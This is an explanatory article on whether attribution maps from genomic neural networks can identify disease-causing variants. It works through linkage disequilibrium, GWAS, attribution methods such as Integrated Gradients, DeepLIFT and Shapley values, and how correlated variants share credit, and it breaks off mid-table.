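# Can attribution maps from neural networks show which genetic variants cause disease?

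## Genetic variants, neural networks and what "cause" means here

Neural networks trained on genetic data can predict a person's risk of a disease, or how active a stretch of DNA will be in a given type of cell, but the predictions come without explanations. To explain them, researchers usually compute an attribution map, which gives each genetic variant, or each letter of DNA, a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate such explanations, describes feature attribution as the most widely used approach for networks in genomics. Whether researchers can treat the highest-scoring variants as causes of the disease depends on some basic genetics, on the type of network that produced the map, and on what "cause" means.

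### Variants, haplotypes and linkage disequilibrium

The human genome is about three billion letters long (A, C, G and T), and most of it is the same in everyone. A variant is a position where people differ. Most often they differ by a single letter, and this kind of variant is called a single nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP. Each version of a variant is an allele. People have two copies of every chromosome apart from the sex chromosomes, one from each parent, so a person carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of a given allele, a number called the dosage.

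A haplotype is the combination of alleles on one copy of a chromosome. Suppose one variant is either G or A, and a second, a few thousand letters away, is either C or T. The table gives invented haplotype counts for 100 chromosomes, beside the counts expected if the two variants were independent.

| Haplotype | Count in 100 chromosomes | Count if independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G–C | 60 | 42 |
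| G–T | 10 | 28 |
| A–T | 30 | 12 |
| A–C | 0 | 18 |

Every A here sits on the same chromosome as a T. This kind of correlation between variants is linkage disequilibrium (LD). *Exact Distribution of Linkage Disequilibrium* gives the two standard measures of it. The first, D, is the frequency of a haplotype minus the product of its alleles' frequencies: for A–T, 0.30 − (0.30 × 0.40) = 0.18. The second, r², rescales D into a squared correlation:

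r² = D² / [p(A) × (1 − p(A)) × p(T) × (1 − p(T))] = 0.0324 / 0.0504 ≈ 0.64

If people mate at random, this equals the squared correlation between the two dosages across people. A value of 0 means no correlation, and 1 means that either variant predicts the other perfectly. In the example, r² is well below 1 even though A never appears without T, because T is more common. *Windfalls and pitfalls* warns that allele frequencies cap r², usually below 1.

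LD arises because a new mutation appears on one chromosome, and descendants inherit it along with the alleles already around it. Recombination, the swapping of segments between the two chromosome copies when eggs and sperm form, gradually breaks up the combination. *LD-Spline* describes how the correlation decays over generations at a rate that depends on genetic distance. Variants that are close together can therefore stay correlated for a very long time.

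### What a genome-wide association study tests

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) looks for variants whose dosage goes along with a trait. Wang and Huang (2022), in *Methods for statistical fine-mapping and their applications to auto-immune diseases*, describe the usual procedure. For one variant at a time, researchers fit a regression of the form

trait = intercept + β × dosage + covariates + error

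where the covariates include age, sex and some summary measures of ancestry. They then test whether the slope β is zero. Because they repeat this for a huge number of variants, they demand a very small p-value, typically below 5 × 10⁻⁸, before they call a variant associated. The method has produced a great many results. Huang, McLean and Franke (2025), in *Twenty years of genome-wide association studies*, date its start to a 2005 study of age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. By 2022 a GWAS of height had turned up 12,111 independent SNPs.

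LD made this affordable. *Strategies for fine-mapping complex traits* explains that a few hundred thousand well-chosen "tagging" SNPs capture enough of the common variation in the genome to locate disease-associated regions, so researchers did not have to measure every variant. But the strongest association in a region often belongs to a tag variant, which predicts the trait only because it is in LD with a causal variant that may not be in the data.

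More data does not fully solve this. Wang and Huang simulated 300 people with two causal variants of equal true effect and a third, harmless variant that correlated modestly with both (r about 0.32 each). The harmless variant picked up part of the signal from each, so it had the largest estimated effect, 7.8 against 5.8 and 5.3, and the smallest p-value. A larger sample would make those estimates more precise, but a regression that tests one variant at a time would still attribute part of both causal effects to the harmless variant. Wang and Huang also cite laboratory work suggesting that most significant GWAS variants have no detectable effect when researchers change them.

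### Cause as the result of an edit

In disease genetics, a variant is causal if changing that one letter of a person's genome at conception, while keeping the rest of the genome and the circumstances of life the same, would change their risk of disease. In the notation of causal inference, Y₁ is the person's outcome with the edit and Y₀ is the outcome without it. The effect on that person is Y₁ − Y₀, and the average effect is the mean of that difference over a population. Nobody can observe both outcomes in one person, so causal claims need either experiments or assumptions.

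"Hold the rest fixed" means holding fixed everything the variant does not affect. If an allele damages the heart by raising blood pressure, blood pressure must be free to change, because it is part of how the allele causes the damage. Most common diseases involve many variants, and an allele that shifts the risk by even a fraction of a percent still counts as a cause.

An effect on a molecule also differs from an effect on a disease. *Leveraging genomic deep learning models for non-coding variant effect prediction* (Kathail, Bajwa and Ioannidis, 2024) separates several levels at which a variant can act: the packaging and chemical marking of DNA, the expression of genes (how much RNA the cell makes from them), the later processing of that RNA, and finally traits and diseases. A variant can have a real effect at one level but none at the next. For example, it might raise a gene's expression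 in skin cells without changing the risk of diabetes.

Even where the chain from mutation to disease seems to hold, a model may cover only part of it. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* reports predictions from AlphaGenome, a leading network that takes DNA letters as input, for mutations that switch on the gene *TAL1* in a T-cell leukaemia. For one of these mutations, the model predicted more *TAL1* RNA and, at the mutated site, more of the chemical marks that accompany active DNA, as experiments had found. But AlphaGenome has no output for leukaemia, so the step from *TAL1* to cancer came from other research.

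### Two kinds of network

A genotype model predicts a person's trait or disease from their dosages. Each training example is a person. *Multimodal deep learning enhances genomic risk prediction for cardiometabolic diseases* (Zhu, Ghose and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example, DeepGP, which was trained on participants of European ancestry in UK Biobank, a large British health study. For each of eight diseases, including stroke and type 2 diabetes, the network receives dosages, age, sex and six measures of ancestry, and returns a probability of disease. It also receives each SNP's position on the chromosome, but not the DNA letters around it.

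Zhu and colleagues began with about 13.3 million SNPs and cut them to roughly 100,000 per disease by running a GWAS, grouping SNPs in LD with one another, and keeping the one with the smallest p-value from each group. They acknowledge that this can discard functional variants. No attribution method can score a variant that the network never received, so if the causal variant was discarded, any credit for its effect must go to other inputs.

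A sequence model takes a stretch of DNA letters as input and predicts a molecular measurement for that stretch. Much of the interest is in regulatory DNA, which controls when and how strongly genes are active. Zeitlinger, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Perspective on recent developments and challenges in regulatory and systems genomics*, describe regulatory sequences as units of 100 to 1,000 letters that contain binding sites for transcription factors, proteins that attach to short DNA patterns and turn genes up or down. Sequence models learn to predict laboratory measurements of where these proteins bind, which DNA is accessible, and how much RNA a gene produces.

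Each training example for a sequence model is a place in the genome. Most of these models learn from assays aligned to one reference genome (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*). Kathail and colleagues add that training uses no data about genetic variation unless researchers tune the model further for that purpose. A typical sequence model has thus learned from thousands of different regulatory regions, but not from the same region with a G in one person and an A in another, and not from any information about who is ill. Nagai and colleagues use a sequence's "function" to mean its molecular activity in an assay, and they explicitly exclude processes at the level of the organism.

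The maps look different too. For a genotype model, the method first gives each person one score per variant. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, trained networks to predict height from more than half a million variants and computed scores for about 33,000 people held out of training. They then averaged the size of each variant's scores across these people, ignoring plus and minus signs. This gives one number per variant, which a researcher can plot along the chromosomes much like GWAS results. Without the signs, these averages don't show whether an allele raised or lowered the predicted height.

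Each attribution map from a sequence model applies to one stretch of DNA. *Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes the most direct way to make one, which is to replace each letter in turn with each of the three alternatives and record how the output changes. A stretch of L letters gives a grid of four rows and L columns. The grid below has invented numbers for the stretch TGATAA, where the output is the predicted accessibility of the DNA.

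| New letter | T | G | A | T | A | A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.0 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.2 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| G | −0.2 | 0 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| T | 0 | −0.8 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.3 |

The four middle letters, GATA, matter most. They are the core of a site that one family of transcription factors binds. Researchers often draw such a map as a sequence logo, in which the height of each letter shows its score, so a binding site appears as a short run of tall letters. Most positions in a real map are ones where people hardly ever differ. To score a variant, researchers run the model once with each allele and compare the two outputs.

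### Model reliance

Both sorts of map describe model reliance, the degree to which a model's output or accuracy depends on a given input. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, made the accuracy version precise. They prefer the term to "variable importance" because it makes clear that the subject is a prediction model. Take a trained model, scramble one input across people so that it no longer carries any information about the outcome, leave the other inputs alone, and measure the error again:

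model reliance = expected error with the input scrambled / expected error without scrambling

A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means scrambling doubles the error. For a trait like height, with thousands of contributing SNPs, the value for any single SNP would likely be barely above 1.

Scrambling is an intervention, and this is probably where much of the confusion starts. Fisher and colleagues are clear that the intervention is on the data, and that its effect is on the model's performance. A causal question in the ordinary sense concerns an intervention on a process in nature. They also prove when the two line up. For an input with two values, such as carrying an allele or not, reliance rises with the size of the true causal effect if three conditions hold:

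- The model is the true average outcome for every combination of inputs.
- Among people who match on all the other inputs, carrying the allele is unrelated to what their outcomes would be with it or without it.
- Every such group contains both carriers and non-carriers.

All three conditions are hard to meet with genetic data. The first is hard to meet because a trained network is only an approximation. The second fails if a neighbouring causal variant is missing from the inputs. The third fails in the haplotype table above, where nobody without a T carries an A, so the comparison can't be made.

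### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who points to a bright spot on an attribution map may have any of these in mind:

1. The model uses this variant: changing it in the input changes the output or the accuracy.
2. This variant is associated with the disease: people with different dosages have the disease at different rates.
3. This variant causes the disease: editing it would change the risk.

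A neural network can use an input that predicts an outcome without causing it. Suppose a network forecasts rain from the instruments in someone's hallway, including a barometer. Changing the barometer reading in its input changes the forecast, so the model uses the reading, and low readings are in fact associated with rain. But pushing the needle down by hand doesn't make it rain, because air pressure affects both the needle and the weather. Similarly, a tag variant can help a model predict disease even though changing the variant itself would not change the risk of disease.

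A SNP's attribution score can also differ from its strength of association. Zhu and colleagues compared DeepGP's attribution scores with the associations in their own GWAS. For coronary artery disease, the two rankings agreed fairly well among SNPs past the genome-wide threshold (a rank correlation of 0.71) but hardly at all across all nominally associated SNPs (about 0.03). Some strongly associated SNPs had low scores, which Zhu and colleagues explain by the network already having the information from correlated SNPs and other inputs. Conversely, SNPs near the genes *PDIA5* and *MPG* scored high for type 2 diabetes without reaching significance in the GWAS. Those scores might reflect interactions that testing one SNP at a time misses, or they might be noise. Zhu and colleagues treat the *PDIA5* signal as a hypothesis and warn against taking any of the scores as evidence of causality.

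A causal variant can show almost no association. In a second simulation by Wang and Huang, two neighbouring causal variants in strong LD (r = 0.73) had large effects in opposite directions. The effects mostly cancelled out, so the p-values were 0.06 and 0.007, and neither variant came close to the significance threshold.

Genetics has an advantage over most observational research because disease cannot change the variants a person inherits, which are set at conception. In a study of blood tests or habits, the disease may have altered the thing that seems to predict it. For example, levels of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, predict heart disease well, but Huang and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly reported a lack of evidence that the protein causes it. Diseased arteries might be raising the level. Ordinary reverse causation is not a problem for inherited variants,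 though it can be for mutations that arise during life, as in a tumour. When an inherited variant and a disease go together, the explanation has to be the variant itself, a nearby variant in LD with it, something in ancestry or family background that goes along with both, the way people came into the study, or chance.

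## What an attribution score computes

An attribution method starts from a trained network, written f, and one input x, such as one person's dosages. Most methods also need a baseline x′, a second input to compare x with. The method returns one number for each entry of x. Six methods are common in work on genetic data, and they compute different things, as a network with only two variants can show.

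### A network small enough to check by hand

Let x₁ and x₂ be the dosages of two variants, and let the network return the risk score

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.3·x₂ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

where ReLU(z), a standard building block of neural networks, equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The formula works out to min(x₁, x₂) + 0.3·x₂. The allele at variant 1 therefore raises the score only as far as the person also carries the allele at variant 2, which is an interaction. These are all the possible scores:

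| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 | x₂ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| x₁ = 1 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| x₁ = 2 | 0 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

The example person has one copy at variant 1 and two at variant 2, and so scores 1.6. For now, the baseline is a person with no copies of either allele, who scores 0.

### Slopes and edits

The simplest attribution score is a slope. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with networks that classify images, and ranked pixels by

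saliencyᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x

ignoring the sign. Their reasoning was that close to any one input a network behaves roughly like a linear model, and the slopes are that model's weights. The example person's slopes are 1 for variant 1 and 0.3 for variant 2. For someone with the dosages the other way round (two copies at variant 1, one at variant 2) they are 0 and 1.3. A person with one copy of each sits exactly on the kink of the ReLU, where there is no slope and the software picks a value by convention.

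Gradient × input multiplies each slope by the dosage, which gives 1 × 1 = 1 and 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that this method implicitly uses an all-zeros input as its baseline.

In silico mutagenesis (ISM), the method behind the letter-by-letter grid in the previous section, edits the input and runs the network again:

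ISMᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ changed)

Removing the single copy at variant 1 lowers the score by 1.0, from 1.6 to 0.6. Removing one of the two copies at variant 2 lowers the score by only 0.3, but removing both lowers it by 1.6. Variant 2 therefore ranks below variant 1 if one copy is removed and above it if both are. The effects of the two full removals add up to 2.6, more than the whole score, because each removal eliminates the interaction, so its contribution is counted twice.

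ISM and slopes can both miss variants that contribute to a prediction, a problem Shrikumar and colleagues call saturation. Suppose a different network returns min(1, x₁ + x₂), so that one copy of either allele is enough for the full score. In a person with one copy of each, removing either copy alone leaves the score at 1, so ISM gives both variants zero even though together they account for the entire prediction.

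### Sharing out a difference

The remaining methods divide the gap f(x) − f(x′) among the inputs, so that the scores add up to it exactly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call this property completeness. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the slope along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

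Here α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input). Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 2), x₂ is larger than x₁ everywhere past the baseline, so the ReLU stays off and the slopes remain 1 and 0.3. The scores are 1 × 1 = 1.0 for x₁ and 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 for x₂. In the saturated network, the line crosses the region where the output is still rising, so each variant gets a score of 0.5, whereas ISM gave zero. Most points on the line represent fractional dosages, which no person has.

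DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, works neuron by neuron. It runs the network on the baseline (which they call the reference) and on the input, and records how far each neuron's output has moved. For a neuron with a single input, a multiplier

m = change in the neuron's output / change in its input

takes the place of the slope, and the method chains multipliers backwards from the prediction to the inputs. In the example, the input to the ReLU is 0 at the baseline and −1 for the person. The ReLU's output is 0 both times, so the multiplier is 0 and no credit passes through. The direct connections leave 1.0 for variant 1 and 0.6 for variant 2.

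Shrikumar and colleagues call that the Rescale rule and saw that it could hide half of an interaction. Their alternative, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions to the neuron's input separately. Variant 1 raises the ReLU's input by 1, and variant 2 lowers it by 2. Variant 1 would raise the ReLU's output by 1 if it acted alone and by 0 if variant 2 had already lowered the input, so its average effect is 0.5. The same averaging gives variant 2 an effect of −0.5. Because f subtracts the ReLU's output, variant 1's score falls by 0.5 and variant 2's rises by 0.5, giving scores of 0.5 and 1.1.

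Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Start at the baseline, switch the inputs to the person's values one at a time, and credit each input with the change it makes. Then average over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average over orders of [v(inputs already switched, plus i) − v(inputs already switched)]

where v is the network's output with only those inputs switched. If variant 1 goes first it adds nothing, and variant 2 then adds 1.6. If variant 2 goes first it adds 0.6, and variant 1 then adds 1.0. The averages are 0.5 and 1.1. With n inputs there are n! orders, so software for real networks has to sample or approximate.

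| Method | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Gradient × input | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| ISM, one copy removed | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| ISM, all copies removed | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The methods rank different variants first because each measures a slightly different property of the same function, and none of them is wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a very similar case, in which Integrated Gradients assigns all the attribution to one input and Shapley values split it equally. They concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

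The same thing happens with DNA letters. Shrikumar and colleagues generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted binding patterns for the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 into some of them. One of the tasks they trained a network on was recognising whether both patterns were present, an interaction much like min(x₁, x₂). Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule sometimes gave a strong TAL1 pattern a total score of zero or less in sequences that contained both patterns. Using RevealCancel in the network's last layer fixed this.

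### The choice of baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues suggest using a baseline input for which the network's output is close to zero, such as a black picture for images. Dosages have no obvious equivalent, because zero copies of an allele is an ordinary genotype and which of the two alleles to count is a convention. The table shows the Integrated Gradients scores of the same person, from the same network, with three baselines. The middle row uses the average dosages of A and T from the haplotype table in the previous section.

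| Baseline | f at the baseline | Variant 1 | Variant 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No copies of either allele | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Average dosages (0.6 and 0.8) | 0.84 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Two copies of both alleles | 2.6 | −1.0 | 0 |

The bottom row shows the scores that a baseline of zeros would give if the data file counted the other allele at each variant. Variant 2's score drops to zero because the person now matches the baseline there. Gradient × input has the same problem, but it is harder to notice because the user never chose a baseline.

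Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to choose a reference by asking what they want to measure differences against. For DNA sequences, they got sensible results using the background frequencies of the four letters as the reference, and also by averaging over shuffled copies of the sequence. For a person's dosages, the population average is probably the easiest reference to defend, because the score then describes why this person's prediction differs from the typical one.

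### What the formulas leave out

All of these formulas use only f, x and x′, and none has a term for whether anyone falls ill. The scores describe the network's input-output behaviour, which Sundararajan and colleagues say this kind of work aims to understand.

Suppose that in one population the two variants cause the disease together, as in the formula for f. In a second population, neither variant has any effect, but each is in perfect LD with an unmeasured causal variant, and the two unmeasured variants interact in the same way. The dosages and diagnoses are identical in the two datasets, so the same training procedure produces the same network, and any attribution method produces the same map. Editing variant 2 would change people's risk only in the first population. Nobody could use the map to tell the two populations apart, even if it were faithful, meaning that it described the network's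 behaviour without error.

The axioms used to justify these methods are rules for dividing a network's output among its inputs, so a method could satisfy all of them on a network that had learned only linkage disequilibrium. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they found no empirical test that could separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network. Besides completeness, their axioms require that an input the function ignores scores zero and that two networks with identical outputs get identical scores (DeepLIFT can violate this second requirement). They argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its type that also treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims,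 and it proves corrected versions using different sets of axioms.

The word "causal" in a method's name can mislead for the same reason. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (Khademi and Honavar, 2020) treats each input as a treatment and the model's output as the outcome, and uses standard tools of causal inference to estimate the input's effect on the output. It calls the result causal attribution, and one of its test cases is a network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease. The term is legitimate because changing an input does cause the output to change, but a reader could easily take a "causal attribution" for Parkinson's severity as a claim about the disease rather than about the model.

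### The dispute over correlated inputs

Computing Shapley values requires a rule for setting the inputs not yet switched to the person's values. The rule can use a single baseline, but most users instead average over the population in one of two ways. S denotes the set of inputs already switched to the person's values.

- Interventional (or marginal) values fill in the absent inputs with those of randomly chosen people, whatever the inputs in S are: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
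- Conditional (or observational) values fill them in from people who match the person on S: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

The two are the same if the inputs are independent, but they can differ a lot when variants are in linkage disequilibrium (LD), even for a very simple model.

Suppose a model computes f = 0.2·x₁ and ignores a second variant, x₂. Both dosages are measured in standard deviations from their averages, so the average person has x₁ = x₂ = 0, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The person whose prediction we want to explain has x₁ = x₂ = 1. Given only that x₂ = 1, the expected value of x₁ is 0.9, so the expected prediction is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

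| Inputs switched on | v, interventional | v, conditional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0.18 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With the interventional method, x₂ adds nothing whether it goes first or second, so its score is 0 and x₁ gets the full 0.2. With the conditional method, x₂ adds 0.18 if it goes first and 0 if it goes second, so its score is ½ × 0.18 = 0.09, almost half the total, even though the model's output doesn't depend on x₂. The remaining 0.11 goes to x₁.

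Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, regard that as a plain error. The designers of SHAP, a software package for Shapley values, defined the scores with conditional averages but, because these are hard to compute, approximated them with independent ones. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was the right definition. They distinguish a feature of the real object from the number entered into the algorithm. Changing one number leaves the others unchanged, even if the real features are correlated, so the absent inputs should come from their ordinary distribution. This makes the score a causal quantity, but only for the technical system. Janzing and colleagues state that Y in their analysis is the system's output and not a property of the world outside it. The name "interventional" can therefore mislead geneticists, who may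 think it refers to interventions on the genome.

However, interventional values mix one person's x₁ with another person's x₂, which can create combinations that do not exist. In the haplotype table of the previous section, nobody carries an A without a T, yet an interventional score would use the network's output for such people. The network was not trained on any such person, so its output is an extrapolation that nothing in the data constrains.

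Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They illustrate the case for interventional values with a model trained on bank loan records to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced the top features with their average values, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with interventional rankings, because conditional rankings included some features that the model used little or not at all.

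They support conditional values with an example from biology. They took the measured activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values. Conditional values can still give credit to a causal gene that the Lasso dropped in favour of a correlated one.

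This seems a fair answer to Janzing and colleagues, but "true to the data" means true to the correlations in the data. Conditional scores give credit to dropped neighbours whether or not they are causal. In the example above, the conditional scores are 0.11 for x₁, the variant the model uses, and 0.09 for x₂. These scores are the same whether x₁ is the causal variant and x₂ a tag, or the reverse. Conditional scores may well produce a better shortlist of candidates, much as a GWAS region does, but they can't show which candidate is causal. The next section covers how a trained network comes to divide credit between such neighbours.

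### When a change in the input matches a change in the world

There is a serious argument for reading some of these scores causally. Set everyone's dosage at one variant to d, leave their other inputs alone, and average the network's outputs:

PD(d) = average over people of f(d, other inputs)

This is called partial dependence, and it is also the interventional v(S) when S contains just that variant. Epidemiologists who want to know what would happen if everyone had dosage d use an adjustment formula:

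E[Y if dosage were d] = average over people of E[Y | dosage = d, other inputs]

If the network has learned the true average outcome, so that f equals E[Y | inputs], the two right-hand sides are identical. Under the right conditions, the computer experiment therefore gives the same answer as the real one.

The statisticians Zhao and Hastie worked out those conditions. *PDP and Causal Interpretation* summarises them as an accurate model, enough domain knowledge to satisfy the back-door criterion, and a tool for plotting the result. The first two resemble the conditions of Fisher and colleagues. Roughly, the back-door criterion requires the other inputs to account for every non-causal reason why the variant and the disease go together, and to exclude anything that the variant itself affects.

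Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, prove a related result for something close to ISM. They switch an input from 0 to 1, hold the other inputs fixed, and average the change in the prediction over a dataset. This average is non-zero exactly when the input is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that:

- the statistical dependences in the data match the causal structure, with no accidental cancellations;
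- the model reproduces the true probabilities of the outcome given the inputs;
- there are no unobserved variables;
- no input is a consequence of the outcome.

In simulated data that met these conditions, with 40 to 80 variables and 10,000 records, the inputs with non-zero effects matched the true direct causes almost perfectly. Cheng and colleagues then relaxed the third condition. If a hidden cause has a measured cause or effect among the inputs, that input can stand in for it, though some false positives appear. Agreement in these simulations fell to between roughly 84% and 99%. If a hidden cause has neither, they call it a standalone cause and conclude that a causal reading is impossible. With six standalone causes, agreement fell to around 70%.

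Genotype data meet some of these conditions unusually well. Inherited variants cannot be consequences of the disease, and the intervention is well defined. Changing a G to an A is one specific change, whereas diet, surgery and illness can all lower a person's body mass index, with different effects on health.

The requirement of an accurate model is much harder to meet. If two variants are in perfect LD, the models 0.2·x₁, 0.2·x₂ and 0.1·x₁ + 0.1·x₂ (in standardised dosages) give the same prediction for every person in the data. More data of that kind cannot show which model is right, so the details of training determine which one is learned. For a person with both inputs at 1, the interventional score of x₂ would be 0, 0.2 or 0.1, respectively. If LD is strong but imperfect, the data do favour one model, but the evidence comes only from the few people whose genotypes at the two variants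 don't match.

Hidden causes are the other serious problem. Many genotype models, including DeepGP, take only a selection of variants as input, so causal variants will often be missing. A tag variant that stays in the model is neither a cause nor an effect of the missing one, since both were inherited together on the same ancestral chromosome. In the classification of Cheng and colleagues, the missing variant would then be a standalone hidden cause, their worst case. Their condition is arguably stricter than necessary. An unmeasured cause that is unrelated to the genotype, such as a chance infection, makes predictions less accurate but doesn't bias the average effect of a variant. Clinical trials don't need to measure every cause of a disease for the same reason. A missing causal variant in LD with a measured one does cause bias, because the network will attribute its effect to the measured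 one.

The remaining assumption is that nothing else, such as ancestry or family background, is associated with both the variant and the disease. Khademi and Honavar point out that observational data alone cannot test this. A causal reading is therefore easiest to defend when the variant has no close correlates, the dataset measures nearly all the variation around it, and ancestry has been accounted for. It is weakest in regions of strong LD, where researchers most want help picking the right variant.

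Accuracy on new data does not show that a model's highest-ranked features are causes either. Cheng and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a random forest on simulated car-insurance claims with known causes. Both were 98.6% accurate. The logistic regression's six highest-ranked features were all direct causes of claim cost, but the random forest ranked accident severity, which is not a direct cause, fourth and fifth.

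### Methods that take a causal graph

Some newer methods require the user to supply the missing causal knowledge. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) uses a graph of which inputs influence which, or at least a partial ordering. When the method switches on an input, the inputs downstream of it change according to the graph, and the others keep their ordinary distribution. In the paper's bicycle rental example, the season affects the temperature, which affects demand. An interventional score assigns nearly all the credit to temperature because the model mostly uses temperature, while a causal Shapley value assigns some to the season.

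Applied to f = 0.2·x₁ with a correlation of 0.9, their formulas give the following scores.

| Assumed relation between the inputs | x₁ (used) | x₂ (unused) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A common cause affects both | 0.20 | 0 |
| x₁ affects x₂ | 0.20 | 0 |
| x₂ affects x₁, averaging over all orders | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| x₂ affects x₁, causes always switched on first | 0.02 | 0.18 |

Every row uses the same model, data and person, so the differences come from what the user assumed and, in the last two rows, from the order of switching.

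The top row applies to variants in LD. Changing one letter of a person's DNA does not change another letter nearby, so a correct causal graph has no arrows between SNPs. The causal Shapley value then equals the interventional one, so supplying the graph adds nothing for these variants, which are the ones geneticists need it for.

A graph can help when a model's inputs include both variants and things that variants affect. Suppose x₂ is a variant that raises blood pressure, x₁, and the model predicts heart disease from blood pressure alone. The variant's interventional score is correctly 0 because the model doesn't use the variant, but that score is misleading about the biology. The scores in the two bottom rows include the variant's indirect effect through blood pressure.

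Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to gradients in *Causal Integrated Gradients*. They make the path from baseline to input follow the graph, and split each score into a direct part and a part that passes through other inputs. They deliberately drop the rule that unused inputs score zero. On the example above, with x₂ affecting x₁, the method gives the same 0.02 and 0.18 as the bottom row. On simulated data with a known causal structure, it matched the accuracy of causal Shapley values and cut the running time from hours to minutes. On measurements of cells exposed to interferon-β, an immune signal, it ranked the transcription factors that drive the response higher than standard Integrated Gradients did, using only an approximate graph. The method suits gene activity data because biologists already know many of the causal links from transcription factors to their target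 genes.

These methods still explain the network's prediction. In the simulated test by Michiels and colleagues, the reference answer was the effect of an intervention on the trained model's output. The graph covers the arrows among the inputs, but the arrow from the inputs to the disease is still whatever the network learned. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) assign credit to the individual arrows of the graph in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, and they state that their goal is to explain single predictions, not to estimate causal effects in a population. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the whole family of methods, that most attributions measure association, and that the assumptions that would make them causal are rarely stated and even more rarely met.

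## How linked variants share credit

The weight a network gives a variant depends on the variant's neighbours as well as its own effect. If two variants are in linkage disequilibrium (LD), a network can predict almost as well from a mixture of both as from the causal one alone, and training optimises only for prediction. Attribution methods then split credit between the two variants as the network does. For linear models, an exact formula gives this split, and much of it carries over to networks.

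### A causal variant and its neighbour

Take two variants whose dosages we standardise to mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. The trait also has variance 1, and

y = 0.2·x₁ + noise

so x₁ is causal and x₂ is not. A GWAS, testing one variant at a time, would find slopes of 0.20 for x₁ and 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18 for x₂. A model that uses both at once predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. With unlimited data and no other constraint, least squares gives the right answer, w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.

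Hardly anyone trains a genotype model without some restraint on the weights, because with more SNPs than people it would fit the noise. The usual restraint is a ridge penalty, which users of neural networks call weight decay. It adds λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the mean squared error. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

(1 + λ)·w₁ + 0.9·w₂ = 0.20

0.9·w₁ + (1 + λ)·w₂ = 0.18

and adding and subtracting these two equations gives

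w₁ + w₂ = 0.38 / (1.9 + λ)

w₁ − w₂ = 0.02 / (0.1 + λ)

The sum of the two variants' weights measures how much the model uses the pair, and the difference measures how it divides that use between them. A penalty of 0.1 lowers the sum only from 0.20 to 0.19 but halves the difference, from 0.20 to 0.10. Because the two dosages nearly always rise and fall together, the data constrain the sum well but the difference very little, so even a mild penalty can shrink the difference substantially.

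| Penalty λ | w₁ (causal) | w₂ (not causal) | Share of weight on x₂ | Squared correlation of prediction and trait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.200 | 0 | 0% | 0.0400 |
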